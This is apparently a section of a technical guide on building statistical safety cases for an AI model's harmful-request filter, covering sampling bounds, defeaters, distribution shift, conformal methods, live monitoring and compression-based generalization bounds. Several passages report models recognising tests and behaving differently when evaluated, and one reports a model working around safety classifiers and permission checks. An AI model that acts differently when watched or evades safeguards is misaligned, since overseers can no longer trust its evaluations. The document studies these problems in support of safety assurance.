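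The company cannot estimate *ρ* from tests with no failures, because every result is the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends margins of error that allow for groups of related questions, but these shrink to zero when nothing fails. The company could estimate *ρ* from an older filter that failed more often, though the new filter may behave differently. A safer method is to count only one randomly chosen prompt from each template. The binomial bound is then valid if the templates are a random sample of the ways people ask.

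Repeated answers to one prompt need the same treatment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. Counting every answer separately would have made the sample for one measurement look more than 100 times larger.

The audit's 13,800 records contain many repeats of this kind. The 3,000 records for the perplexity filter come from 100 prompts, six models and five thresholds. The filter scores the prompt, not the answer, so the model makes no difference, and a prompt below the lowest threshold is below all five. The evidence is therefore 0 detections in 100 prompts, and some of those prompts may share a template.

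### Recording doubts in Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a method for writing safety cases in which the writers look for defeaters, which are reasons their argument might be wrong. The search is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only the evidence that supports what one already believes.

A defeater is an objection to a claim, to its evidence or to the reasoning that connects them. Someone who objects that a customer got bomb instructions past the filter last week is disputing the claim. Objecting that the reviewers miss a tenth of harmful answers disputes the evidence, and objecting that 9,000 prompts from 90 templates are not 9,000 independent tests disputes the reasoning.

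*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to handle concerns about a safety case. Anyone with a concern attaches it to the relevant part of the case. Until someone resolves it, the claim it affects counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on that one, up to the top of the case. If the developer investigates and finds that the concern is wrong, they keep a record of why for later readers who may have the same worry. If it is right, the developer must change the argument or the system, or accept the problem as a residual risk and justify why it is small enough.

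The doubt about the reviewers is justified, so the company runs more tests, reaches 12,100 without a failure and revises the argument. The doubt no longer applies, but the company keeps it in the file with an explanation so that nobody later cuts the number of tests back to 9,000 to save money.

One unresolved doubt, however vague, is enough to leave the top claim unsupported. This prevents a developer from outweighing an awkward question with favourable evidence. Gohar and colleagues ask for a reason with each objection to discourage frivolous ones. Their template, the Defeater Card, also has fields for the underlying assumption, severity, trigger, monitoring and remaining risk.

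In one of the two worked examples, a drone's developers assume that combining several sensors makes it better at detecting nearby aircraft. But combining badly calibrated sensors makes their shared errors worse. The drone took evasive action late in two of eight test flights. The card lists the conditions that cause the problem, such as glare near the horizon, and states that the proposed fix isn't available on every drone. It has fields for who found the problem and when, but none for who must monitor it afterwards or when the entry expires, so a company using the card should add both.

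Neither method guarantees that anyone will think of the right doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the systematic search for them to separate work, and Gohar and colleagues warn that a developer could list many trivial doubts to make the case look well tested. This would be harder if an outside reviewer could add doubts that the developer cannot delete.

### A complete entry

This is the company's entry for its reviewers, with invented results.

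| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Statement** | The two reviewers, using version 3 of the written criteria, mark at least 80% of this assistant's seriously harmful answers as harmful. |
| **Kind** | Fact about the exact system tested, including its judge. |
| **Claim that depends on it** | With 95% confidence, the filter misses at most 1 in 3,000 dangerous requests. The evidence is 12,100 independent tests without a failure. |
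| **Why we believe it** | Weapons specialists hid 100 harmful answers among the test answers. The reviewers caught 90, so with 99% confidence they catch at least 80%. |
| **Test that would refute it** | Two weeks after launch, the specialists hide 100 new harmful answers among answers to customers. We treat the statement as false if the reviewers miss more than 20. Reviewers who catch 90% would do this about once in 1,000 tries. |
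| **Effect if false** | If the reviewers catch only 70%, the same tests support a limit of about 1 in 2,600. We withdraw the claim until we have run enough further tests. |
| **Who watches it** | The head of testing, who does not manage the reviewers. |
| **Expires** | 30 days after launch, or as soon as we change the model, its settings, the filter, the criteria or either reviewer. |
| **Doubt raised** | Harmful answers that get past the filter may be harder to recognise than the hidden ones. |
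| **Resolution** | Of the hidden answers, 40 came from successful attacks, and the reviewers caught 35. This is too few to show a catch rate of 80% for such answers alone. At 75%, the limit would be about 1 in 2,800. The head of safety accepted this as a residual risk. |

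## Checking the guarantee against distribution shift

The company tests its filter before launch, but its claim covers the requests that customers send afterwards. A distribution shift is a difference between the test inputs and those requests. It affects proofs, sampling bounds and attack tests differently, so the company needs to know which parts of its evidence would still hold after a shift.

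### What survives a change of inputs

A pointwise certificate remains true for its own input. If the company has proved that its small classifier returns "dangerous" everywhere in the box around one request, the proof holds no matter who sends that request or how often. But the share of requests that have a certificate can fall. Suppose the company can certify 80% of requests about explosives and 30% of those about poisons. If customers switch from asking about explosives to asking about poisons, the claim "we can certify 80% of dangerous requests" becomes false, although every certificate is still true.

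If the deployment distribution differs from the test distribution, the 9,000 clean tests don't justify a sampling bound for deployment without a further argument. Conformal risk control has the same weakness. A successful attack still proves that a failure exists, whatever inputs customers send.

Some shifts make the company's claim false without making the filter any worse. For example, if the share of dangerous requests rises, there will be more harmful answers each month even if the filter still misses only 1 in 3,000 dangerous requests.

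### Two corrections to the failure rate

The company can still bound the new failure rate if it can limit how much the requests change. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of request *x* in testing and *Q*(*x*) its probability in deployment. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that the system fails on *x*, which stays the same as long as nobody changes the system or the judge. The two failure rates are then

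*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) *h*(*x*) and *q* = Σ *Q*(*x*) *h*(*x*).

The total variation distance *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of requests. To find it, add up *Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*) over all the requests that have become more likely. The rise in the failure rate, *q* − *p*, is the sum of (*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)) *h*(*x*). Requests that have become less likely can only reduce this sum, and *h*(*x*) is never above 1, so

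*q* ≤ *p* + *d*.

The other correction uses ratios. If no request becomes more than *w* times as likely, then *Q*(*x*) ≤ *w* × *P*(*x*) for every *x*, and

*q* ≤ *w* × *p*.

With a distance of 0.01, the company's bound of 1 in 3,000 becomes 1/3,000 + 0.01, or about 1 in 97. With a ratio of 10, it becomes 1 in 300.

Real shifts can be as bad as the first correction allows. If someone publishes a rewording that always gets past the filter, and 1% of dangerous requests soon use it, the failure rate becomes about 1 in 97. The ratio correction doesn't help here, because nobody used the rewording before the shift, which makes the ratio infinite.

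More testing can compensate for a known ratio. About 90,000 tests without a failure support a limit of 1 in 30,000, which a tenfold correction raises to 1 in 3,000. But more testing can't compensate for a distance of 0.01, because the failure rate in deployment could still be 1% even if the system passes every test.

The company can also combine the corrections. Suppose at most 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests in deployment belong to kinds that have become more than three times as likely. Even if the filter misses all of these, the failure rate is at most 3/3,000 + 1/10,000, or about 1 in 900.

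### Why samples cannot confirm the size of a shift

Both corrections need an upper limit on the shift, and comparing samples of requests cannot provide one that is tight enough.

People word almost every request differently, so two samples share hardly any exact text even if they come from the same distribution. To compare them, the company has to group the requests, for instance into 100 equally common topics. Chance alone then makes two samples of 9,000 requests differ by a distance of about 0.06, far more than the shift of 0.0003 that could double a failure rate of 1 in 3,000. Grouping also hides changes within a topic, such as a new way of phrasing questions about poisons. The comparison can therefore prove that the requests have changed if the measured difference is large, but it cannot prove that they have stayed close enough.

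The ratio is even harder to confirm, because it must hold for every kind of request, including kinds missing from the tests. Suppose one trick always defeats the filter, and its share of dangerous requests rises from 1 in 100,000 before launch to 1 in 1,000 afterwards. A set of 9,000 tests has a 91% chance of containing no example of the trick, so the filter can pass and then fail three times as often as the company allows. A sample of 9,000 later requests would contain about nine examples, but someone would have to notice what they had in common. Even then, the company would know only that the trick's earlier share was probably below 1 in 3,000. It couldn't rule out a share of zero, which would make the ratio infinite.

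The company therefore has to justify its value of *d* or *w* using what it knows about its customers, and list that value among its assumptions.

### Conformal methods under shift

Conformal prediction puts a range around a model's prediction and guarantees that the range contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It sets the width of the range from the model's errors on calibration examples. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to cases where the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and answers does not. It weights each calibration error by how many times more likely its input is in deployment than in calibration.

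They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils, using a linear model to predict the noise level. After they resampled the test data to favour certain conditions, ordinary 90% ranges contained the true value only 82.2% of the time. Weighting by the exact ratios raised this to 90.8%. The results also varied more from one random split of the data to another, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate. A common rule of thumb puts the effective number of examples at

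(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

If 90 examples have a weight of 0.5 and 10 have a weight of 5.5, the 100 examples are worth about 31.

The guarantee requires the ratio for every example. A developer can estimate the ratios by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from live ones, but errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. The method also assumes that each input leads to the same answers as before. For the assistant, this is true if the company leaves the system unchanged and counts everything the system reads as input, including earlier messages. Finally, every kind of live request must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration set, because weighting the examples cannot make up for missing ones.

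Later work extends the method and tightens its guarantee. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers label shift, in which the mix of answers changes but each answer still goes with the same kinds of input. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) covers guarantees for the particular calibration set a developer has, including when the ratios are estimated. In one of its examples, a small group of inputs becomes about 21 times as likely while the rest hardly change. A bound based on the largest ratio then treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller. At that rate, the company's 9,000 tests would count as about 430. The paper reduces this loss by capping the ratio at a justified level.

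Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow for shifts that nobody has measured. The developer fixes a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, usually giving recent examples more. The guaranteed coverage then falls by at most

Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ ÷ (1 + Σ *w*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes if example *i* swaps places with the new input. For independent examples, *d*ᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions behind those two points.

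Suppose a developer has one example from each of the past 499 days, and the distribution differs from today's by an additional 0.001 for each day back. With equal weights, the formula allows a loss of about 50 percentage points. If each day has 98% of the weight of the day after it, the possible loss falls to about 10 points. If the ratio is 90% instead, the possible loss falls to about 2 points, but the examples then have a total weight of only 9, which is too little for any guarantee above 90%.

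On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal ranges fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to it. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who uses the weighted method is assuming the weighted distances are small. The method suits a forecast that is allowed to be wrong one time in ten much better than a filter that is allowed to fail one time in 3,000.

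### Certified accuracy under a bounded shift

Total variation distance does not measure how far inputs move. If a new lens makes every photograph slightly darker, no new photograph is identical to an old one, so *d* could be 1, which would make the first correction useless. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) instead uses Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other.

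Their system classifies a noisy copy of each input. As in randomized smoothing, a small movement of the input can then change the classifier's expected accuracy only slightly. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, an average movement of ε changes the overall accuracy by at most

2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.

With smoothing noise of σ = 0.5 and an average shift of ε = 0.1, accuracy can fall by at most 8 percentage points. The bound covers any shift of that average size, even if an attacker alters some images a lot and others hardly at all. It requires only one noisy copy of each input, while ordinary smoothing certificates require thousands.

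Kumar and colleagues certified image classifiers against changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. To use such a certificate, a company has to know which kind of change will occur and limit its average size, and the change must not alter the correct answer. A camera maker might be able to do this by measuring how its lenses age. Even then, the method is too coarse for very low failure rates, because keeping the increase in failures below 1 in 3,000 would require an average change of less than a thousandth of σ. The method is even harder to apply to customers' requests, since there is no natural measure of how much a request changes when someone presents it as fiction.

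### New uses and different users

The mix of requests can change when a product attracts new people or its existing customers find new uses for it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a model has no single reliability, because two groups of users can send different requests and want different things from the answers. For example, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Someone whose work is 80% like the first test and 20% like the second would get a correct answer about 84% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be about 62%.

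People also phrase the same request differently. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Estimating a failure rate from such results also requires knowing which formats customers use.

Suppose the company launches the assistant in a second language, which soon accounts for 5% of dangerous requests. If the filter misses 1 in 100 of these and still misses 1 in 3,000 of the rest, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 1,200. With separate test results for each language, the company could recalculate the overall rate whenever the mix of languages changed. It couldn't do this if every test was in the first language, because it would have no failure rate for the second. Zhao proposes a research agenda, not a tested method, and limits it to ordinary use because attackers choose their requests.

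### Updates, long conversations and tools

Updating the model changes *h*(*x*) itself, so neither correction applies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that a newer model can be worse in one respect and better in others. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. The safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's own website improved its handling of harmful requests, but a business that uses a different system prompt cannot rely on that improvement.

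In a conversation, the model reads the earlier messages along with the latest one, so its inputs differ from the single requests in the company's tests. Pratap and colleagues' audit included a model that refused every single-turn attack but gave in to most four-turn attacks. If the failure rate is at most 1 in 3,000 at every turn, a conversation with ten dangerous requests has at most a 1 in 300 chance of producing a harmful answer, even if the failures are related. But only tests of whole conversations can show whether the rate rises in later turns.

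Tools are another source of distribution shift. An agent that searches the web or edits files creates some of its own later inputs, and a website or external program can change while the model stays the same. Zhao suggests treating a complete task as the unit of testing, with fixed rules for when it starts and ends. The judge then has to check the agent's actions as well as its final answer, because an agent could delete a customer's files and still write a harmless reply.

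### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave transcripts of tests and of real use to 12 models and asked which were which. They measured the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

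These scores imply a large distribution shift. A score of 0.76 requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.31 between the two sets of transcripts, and 0.89 requires at least 0.53. The first correction would then allow a failure rate of more than 30%. The company's own tests may be more realistic than these benchmarks, and some of the difference comes from which model wrote the real transcripts. Still, a company that claims a distance of 0.01 should be able to show that its model cannot distinguish its tests from real use.

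Being able to recognise a test is not the same as acting on it, and Li and colleagues measured only the ability. The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias of almost all of them.
- Abdelnabi and Salem's *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. Making Qwen3 less aware doubled the share of harmful tasks it carried out, from 20% to 42%. Making QwQ more aware raised its share from 36% to 56%, perhaps because it assumed that nothing in a test has real consequences.
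- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It cites another in which the effect on open models' answers was small at most.

Because the direction varies, the company cannot simply add a safety margin to its test results.

Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable check either. In April 2026, Anthropic reported signs of test awareness in 7.6% of Claude Mythos Preview's turns in automated safety tests, and most of those turns contained no mention of being tested. The figure was about 0.3% in internal coding work, though part of the gap might be due to the much higher stakes in the tests. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness in an early version, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly in helping people misuse the model.

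In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use a harmless programming habit more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning, a gap of 7% between tests and real use remained in one model, and a gap of 65.3% remained in a smaller one.

In the extreme case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it sees a sign of testing and badly otherwise. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish such a model from one that always behaves well. At least one outside evaluator has acted on this concern, declining to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

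The company can reduce the problem by sending real customers' requests through the same servers, with the same hidden instructions, as in normal use. It could also have the new model rewrite the last few replies in real conversations, although Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses real transcripts to separate clues in the task from clues in the simulated environment. Making this distinction would help the company decide what to fix. The best protection is to measure failures in real use, because there is no test for the model to recognise.

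### Monitoring live traffic

Random sampling finds very few of the failures that matter here. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen answers a day, they will see a dangerous request about once every ten days. The company therefore needs a second, more cautious classifier to screen every answer, with reviewers checking the ones it flags. A small random sample is still useful for spotting new languages, topics and styles.

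Live monitoring can also find behaviour that tests miss. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tries has a 41% chance of not appearing in 9,000 tests.

Even perfect monitoring could not confirm the company's claim in the 30 days it remains valid. The assistant receives about 3,000 dangerous requests in that time, and handling all of them without a failure would support an upper limit of only 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Monitoring is better at detecting that something has gone badly wrong.

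The company will want to check the results every day, but if it runs a separate test each day with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty days is 79%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents tests that keep the chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit however often someone checks. The tests also ignore shifts that don't increase the model's errors.

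A simple test of this kind keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each dangerous request, the company multiplies the score by

(probability of the result if the failure rate is 1 in 300) ÷ (probability if it is 1 in 3,000).

Each failure multiplies the score by 10, and each success multiplies it by about 0.997. If the true failure rate is 1 in 3,000 or lower, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the company can raise the alarm at 20.

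Two failures among the first 500 dangerous requests, about five days' worth, would set off the alarm. If the failure rate had risen to 1 in 97, the second failure would come after about two days on average. Smaller rises are much harder to detect. For a threefold rise, to 1 in 1,000, even a score designed for that rate would need about 69 days on average, and the certificate would have expired by then.

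The score also falls during a long run of successes. After 3,000 successes it is about 0.0001, so a sudden deterioration would take much longer to detect. Change-detection methods avoid this problem by restarting repeatedly or by looking back from the most recent data. The method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) detects larger increases in errors sooner, on average.

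The company can also monitor the requests, without waiting for anyone to judge the answers. A conformal test martingale, another running score, grows when new inputs look unusual compared with earlier ones. But it can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a rush of questions about holidays. *WATCH* (2025) uses weights to adapt to mild shifts, so that it raises alarms mainly for severe ones, and helps identify the cause. Unlike an alarm based on failures, which is a reason to withdraw the claim, an alarm based on inputs is a reason to run new tests on the unfamiliar requests.

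### When the certificate lapses

The company should decide before launch which events will end the guarantee, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain each one away. Zhao recommends treating changes to the service, its use and the judge separately, since they invalidate different parts of the evidence. The company could adopt these rules:

| Event | Evidence that lapses | Response |
|---|---|---|
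| The company changes the model, its hidden instructions or its settings | Sampling bound and attack tests | Keep the old version in service until the new one passes fresh tests |
| The company retrains the small classifier in the filter | The same, plus its proofs and smoothing certificates | Test again and recompute the certificates |
| The company adds a language or a tool | Sampling bound, for the new kinds of request | Keep the addition switched off until tests cover it |
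| Dangerous requests exceed 1 in 10,000 | The limit of one harmful answer a month, but not the filter's failure rate | Calculate a stricter target and test against it |
| The reviewers' criteria change | Sampling bound | Judge the stored answers again |
| The failure score reaches 20 | Sampling bound | Withdraw the claim and restrict the assistant the same day |
| Thirty days pass | The whole claim | Renew it with recent requests or withdraw it |

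Renewal requires 12,100 clean tests, allowing for harmful answers that the reviewers miss. These tests take two reviewers about 400 hours. Recent customer requests would make the best test set, but the assistant receives only about 3,000 dangerous ones a month, so the company would have to add older requests or write new ones.

Zhao suggests light monitoring between fuller rounds of testing, so that not every release needs a full round. That is reasonable while the system stays the same, but after an update, a threefold rise in failures could go unnoticed for two months. A company that wants to keep its claim while updating the assistant every week would need 400 hours of review for each update. It would do better to combine its changes into one tested release a month.

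## Reporting bounds that are too weak to support the claim

The company may reach its launch date with 4,000 clean tests instead of 12,100, or with a certificate that covers only small changes to a request. The resulting bound can be true but too weak to support the claim. The company then has to decide how to report the bound, how far its argument may rely on it, and whether to publish it.

### Four kinds of weak bound

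Some bounds are trivially true. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) fine-tunes five existing safety judges, which are language models that label answers as safe or unsafe. The usual method, LoRA, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. With about 300,000 labelled answers from the public BeaverTails dataset, the upper bound on the error rate of a judge trained this way was 100%, which is true of any judge. In ordinary tests, the LoRA-trained judges made fewer mistakes than the judges with better bounds.

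Other bounds are informative but still too high to support the claim. Lamb and colleagues also trained the judges with LoRA-GT, which adjusts only a few numbers in each layer. The upper bounds on these judges' error rates, at 95% confidence, ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so these bounds show that the judges do better than chance. But the company needs a judge that misses at most 20% of harmful answers. If half the answers are harmful, an overall error rate of 16.9% could mean that the judge misses 33.8% of them.

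A bound can also cover a smaller set of perturbations than real attackers use, as the certified image radii did. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) certifies conversations against an attacker who may change up to five characters of a message. The paper states that this certificate does not cover Crescendo attacks, which steer the conversation towards a harmful subject over several turns. In its tests of Crescendo-style attacks, the models stayed safe more often than the certified minimum, but this test result does not extend the certificate.

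Their guarantee also weakens as a conversation continues. If an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success at each turn, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is 60% after 10 turns and 8% after 50. Liu and colleagues get a slower decline by assuming that safe conversations tend to keep a margin of safety. They estimate this tendency from samples, but their theorem requires it in every safe state and against every permitted attack.

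*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise limits its guarantee to a set of permitted changes. If 95% of inputs keep their answer under every permitted change, attacks that use only those changes can succeed on at most 5% of inputs. Jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, fall outside the permitted changes. For these attacks, the paper proposes only an estimate fitted to data.

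Finally, a bound can cover a different system from the one the company deploys. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives bounds for compressed models that kept 84% to 97% of the original models' accuracy. A company that deployed one of the original models could not cite the bound for its compressed version.

### Why bounds weaken as models grow

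Lamb et al. and Zhu et al. both use compression-based generalization bounds. A generalization bound gives an upper limit on how much worse a model may do on new examples than on its training examples. A developer can't apply the binomial bound to training examples, because training selected the model for doing well on them. A generalization bound has to allow for every model that training could have produced, since any of them might have done well on those examples by luck.

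Compression limits how many models there are to allow for. If a file of *C* bits is enough to reconstruct the model, there are at most 2^*C* models with files of that length. The bound divides its permitted chance of error among all possible files and gives the shorter ones larger shares. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, set out a standard version. For errors counted as 0 or 1, it is

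true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(1/*δ*)) ÷ 2*m*),

where *m* is the number of independent training examples and 1 − *δ* is the confidence level. The square root is the penalty for having chosen the model with the same data.

Suppose a developer has 500,000 training prompts and will accept a penalty of 0.1. The terms in the inner brackets can then sum to at most 2 × 500,000 × 0.1² = 10,000. At 95% confidence, this limits *C* to about 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes, about a page of plain text.

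A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes 4 trillion bits. For the same penalty, the developer would need

(4 × 10¹² × ln 2) ÷ (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴,

or about 140 trillion prompts. At a million requests a day, the company would take 380,000 years to collect them.

Developers can avoid most of this penalty by treating a published base model as given and describing only what they changed, but even that description is often too long to give a useful bound. In Lamb and colleagues' BeaverTails experiments, ordinary LoRA adapters took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. By the formula above, the smallest would carry a penalty of 96 percentage points. A LoRA-GT adapter for a judge with 8 billion parameters can take as few as 80 bits, which would carry a penalty of about 1 point. The size of the adapter affected the bounds more than the size of the judge.

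Large models can therefore have good bounds if their descriptions stay short. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) describes a model through its training instead of its weights. A student model generates possible training examples from a known random seed, a teacher model picks which ones the student learns from, and the file records only the picks. Anyone with the file can repeat the training and get the same student. When training data grew in proportion to model size, the file grew more slowly than the model, so the bound became tighter with scale.

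This result shows that bounds need not weaken as models grow. They weaken when the description stores something for every parameter and the amount of data grows more slowly than the number of parameters. But Qiu and colleagues' bound covers only the student, not the teacher, and concerns how well the student predicts text rather than whether its answers are harmful. They also calculated the length of the file without producing it, because encoding a model this way can be too slow to be practical.

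### From the first language-model bounds to Qwen3.5-4B

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024, first circulated in 2023) gave the first informative bounds of this kind for language models, covering models with up to 849 million parameters. The method counted each training document as one example, so it had few examples and needed extreme compression, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

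In their second paper, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues counted tokens instead of documents as examples. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so they used a martingale inequality, which doesn't require independent examples. One of their datasets had 1.2 trillion tokens, while LLaMA2-70B takes about 140 billion bits to store at 2 bits per parameter. They obtained an informative bound for that model, which people were using. However, the bound covers new next tokens only in contexts that appeared in the training data.

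In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported bounds for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. They worked in four steps:

1. Train a teacher by reinforcement learning, with an ordinary LoRA adapter.
2. Train a student to imitate it. The student is the same base model with only 3,984 adjustable numbers. It writes its own answers, and the teacher provides feedback on every token.
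3. Round each of the student's numbers to one of five values.
4. Compress the result, which takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, or less than a kilobyte.

The teacher's size doesn't matter, because the penalty depends only on the final file. Training the small student by reinforcement learning without a teacher lowered certified accuracy by 15 points on average.

Across the four tasks (mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries), the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. For mathematics, with 456,285 prompts and 7,726 bits, the compression penalty accounts for about 8.6 points of the gap between the student's certified and measured accuracy. Measuring accuracy on a random 4,096 of the prompts, instead of all of them, adds about 2.2 points.

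### What the Qwen3.5-4B bound leaves out

The bound covers the compressed student, and only on prompts from the same distribution as its training data. It also holds only if the base model is independent of those prompts. Many of the prompts came from public datasets older than Qwen3.5, so the model's developers may have trained on some of them. A reviewer should ask about this, because the formula adds no penalty for information already in the base model.

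The bound also doesn't show that the model can withstand attack, because it limits the average error over prompts that were not chosen to cause errors. It covers whether answers are correct, not whether they are harmless, and a model that writes working code might also write working malware for someone who asks.

A company that can collect fresh labelled prompts can get a tighter bound from an ordinary test. Zhu and colleagues prove that the compression penalty disappears when the test prompts were not used to choose the model. By their formula, 4,096 fresh prompts with 64 answers each would put the bound within 2.4 percentage points of the measured accuracy. This works for a model of any size, including the teacher.

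The difference is much greater for rare failures. With an adapter of only 80 bits, the company's filter would have to handle about 220,000 training examples of dangerous requests without a mistake to support a limit of 1 in 3,000, even using the tighter formula from Lamb and colleagues. With perfect reviewers, 9,000 fresh requests would be enough. Compression bounds are more useful when labelled data is too scarce to hold any back, or when researchers want to know why a model generalises. Lamb and colleagues obtained informative bounds from as few as 792 examples.

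### A form for reporting weak bounds

A reviewer needs more than the number to judge a weak bound. The company can use the same short form for each one, stating the number, the target, the ratio between them, the system covered, why the bound is weak, what would tighten it, and how much the safety argument relies on it.

Suppose the company wants to replace its reviewers with an automated judge fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA. It has also run 4,000 of its 12,100 planned tests of the filter, and the filter has passed them all. The results in the table are invented, though the judge's bound matches what Lamb and colleagues found.

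| | Automated judge | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | Wrong on at most 100% of answers, with 95% confidence | Misses at most 1 in 990 dangerous requests, with 95% confidence |
| **Target** | Misses at most 20% of harmful answers | Misses at most 1 in 3,000 |
| **Ratio** | 5 | About 3 |
| **System covered** | The judge with its compressed adapter, which is not in use | The version that customers will use |
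| **Inputs tried** | 300,000 labelled answers, all included | 4,000 independent requests, all included |
| **Reason for weakness** | The adapter takes 5 million bits, too many for 300,000 examples | Too few tests |
| **What would tighten it** | A test on fresh labelled answers, or a far smaller adapter | The remaining 8,100 tests, if the filter passes them all |
| **Credit taken** | None; the human reviewers stay | Supports an average of three harmful answers a month, not one |

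The filter's figure of 1 in 990 accounts for reviewers catching only 80% of harmful answers. At that rate, 3,000 dangerous requests a month would lead to about three harmful answers a month.

The two ratios are fairly close, although the filter's bound is useful and the judge's is worthless. A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so with a target of 20% the ratio can't exceed 5. Readers who compared only the ratios would think the judge had nearly as much support as the filter. A trivial bound should therefore get no credit, whatever its ratio.

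In some cases the company can't calculate a ratio because the two changes have no common unit, as with five changed characters and a request rewritten as fiction. The company should then write "not comparable" and use the bound only to support a claim about small edits. If the bound covers a different system, the company should not use it to support a claim about the deployed system unless it has separate evidence that the two behave alike.

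The reason a bound is weak determines what the company should do next. For the LoRA-GT judges on BeaverTails, most of the 16.9% to 22.6% bounds comes from mistakes the judges made on the training data, so more examples or a shorter file would barely improve them. The company would need a more accurate judge.

### Inputs that got no certificate

The row for inputs tried should include those the method failed to certify. *Lumos* (2025) tested ten prompts, each with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks, and reports lower and upper limits on the probability of a safe answer for every prompt. The lower limits for Qwen3-4B averaged 52%. Three of them were zero, and leaving those out would have raised the average to 75%.

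The full table also helps explain why the bounds are weak, which the average alone could not do. The highest lower limit for Qwen3-4B was 79.13%, which several prompts shared. The three worst prompts all had an upper limit of 20.87%, which is exactly 100% minus 79.13%. This suggests that 79.13% was the highest lower limit possible with this number of tests, even if the model never gave an unsafe answer.

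The company should also report how many prompts a verifier left open, as BEAVER often did, separately from the number of proven failures.

The same rule applies to methods and settings as to abandoned test runs. Compression bounds can account directly for choosing the best of several attempts. Zhu and colleagues tried ten degrees of rounding and added 4 bits to each file, enough to record which one they chose. With most other bounds, the company has to divide the permitted chance of error among its attempts.

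### Whether to publish weak bounds

The main argument against publishing weak bounds is that people may find them reassuring. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) presents bounds for fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 under a heading that includes "The Safety Certificate", but the bounds concern how well the models predict text compared with random guessing. A model trained on bomb-making instructions could get an excellent bound of this kind by predicting those instructions accurately.

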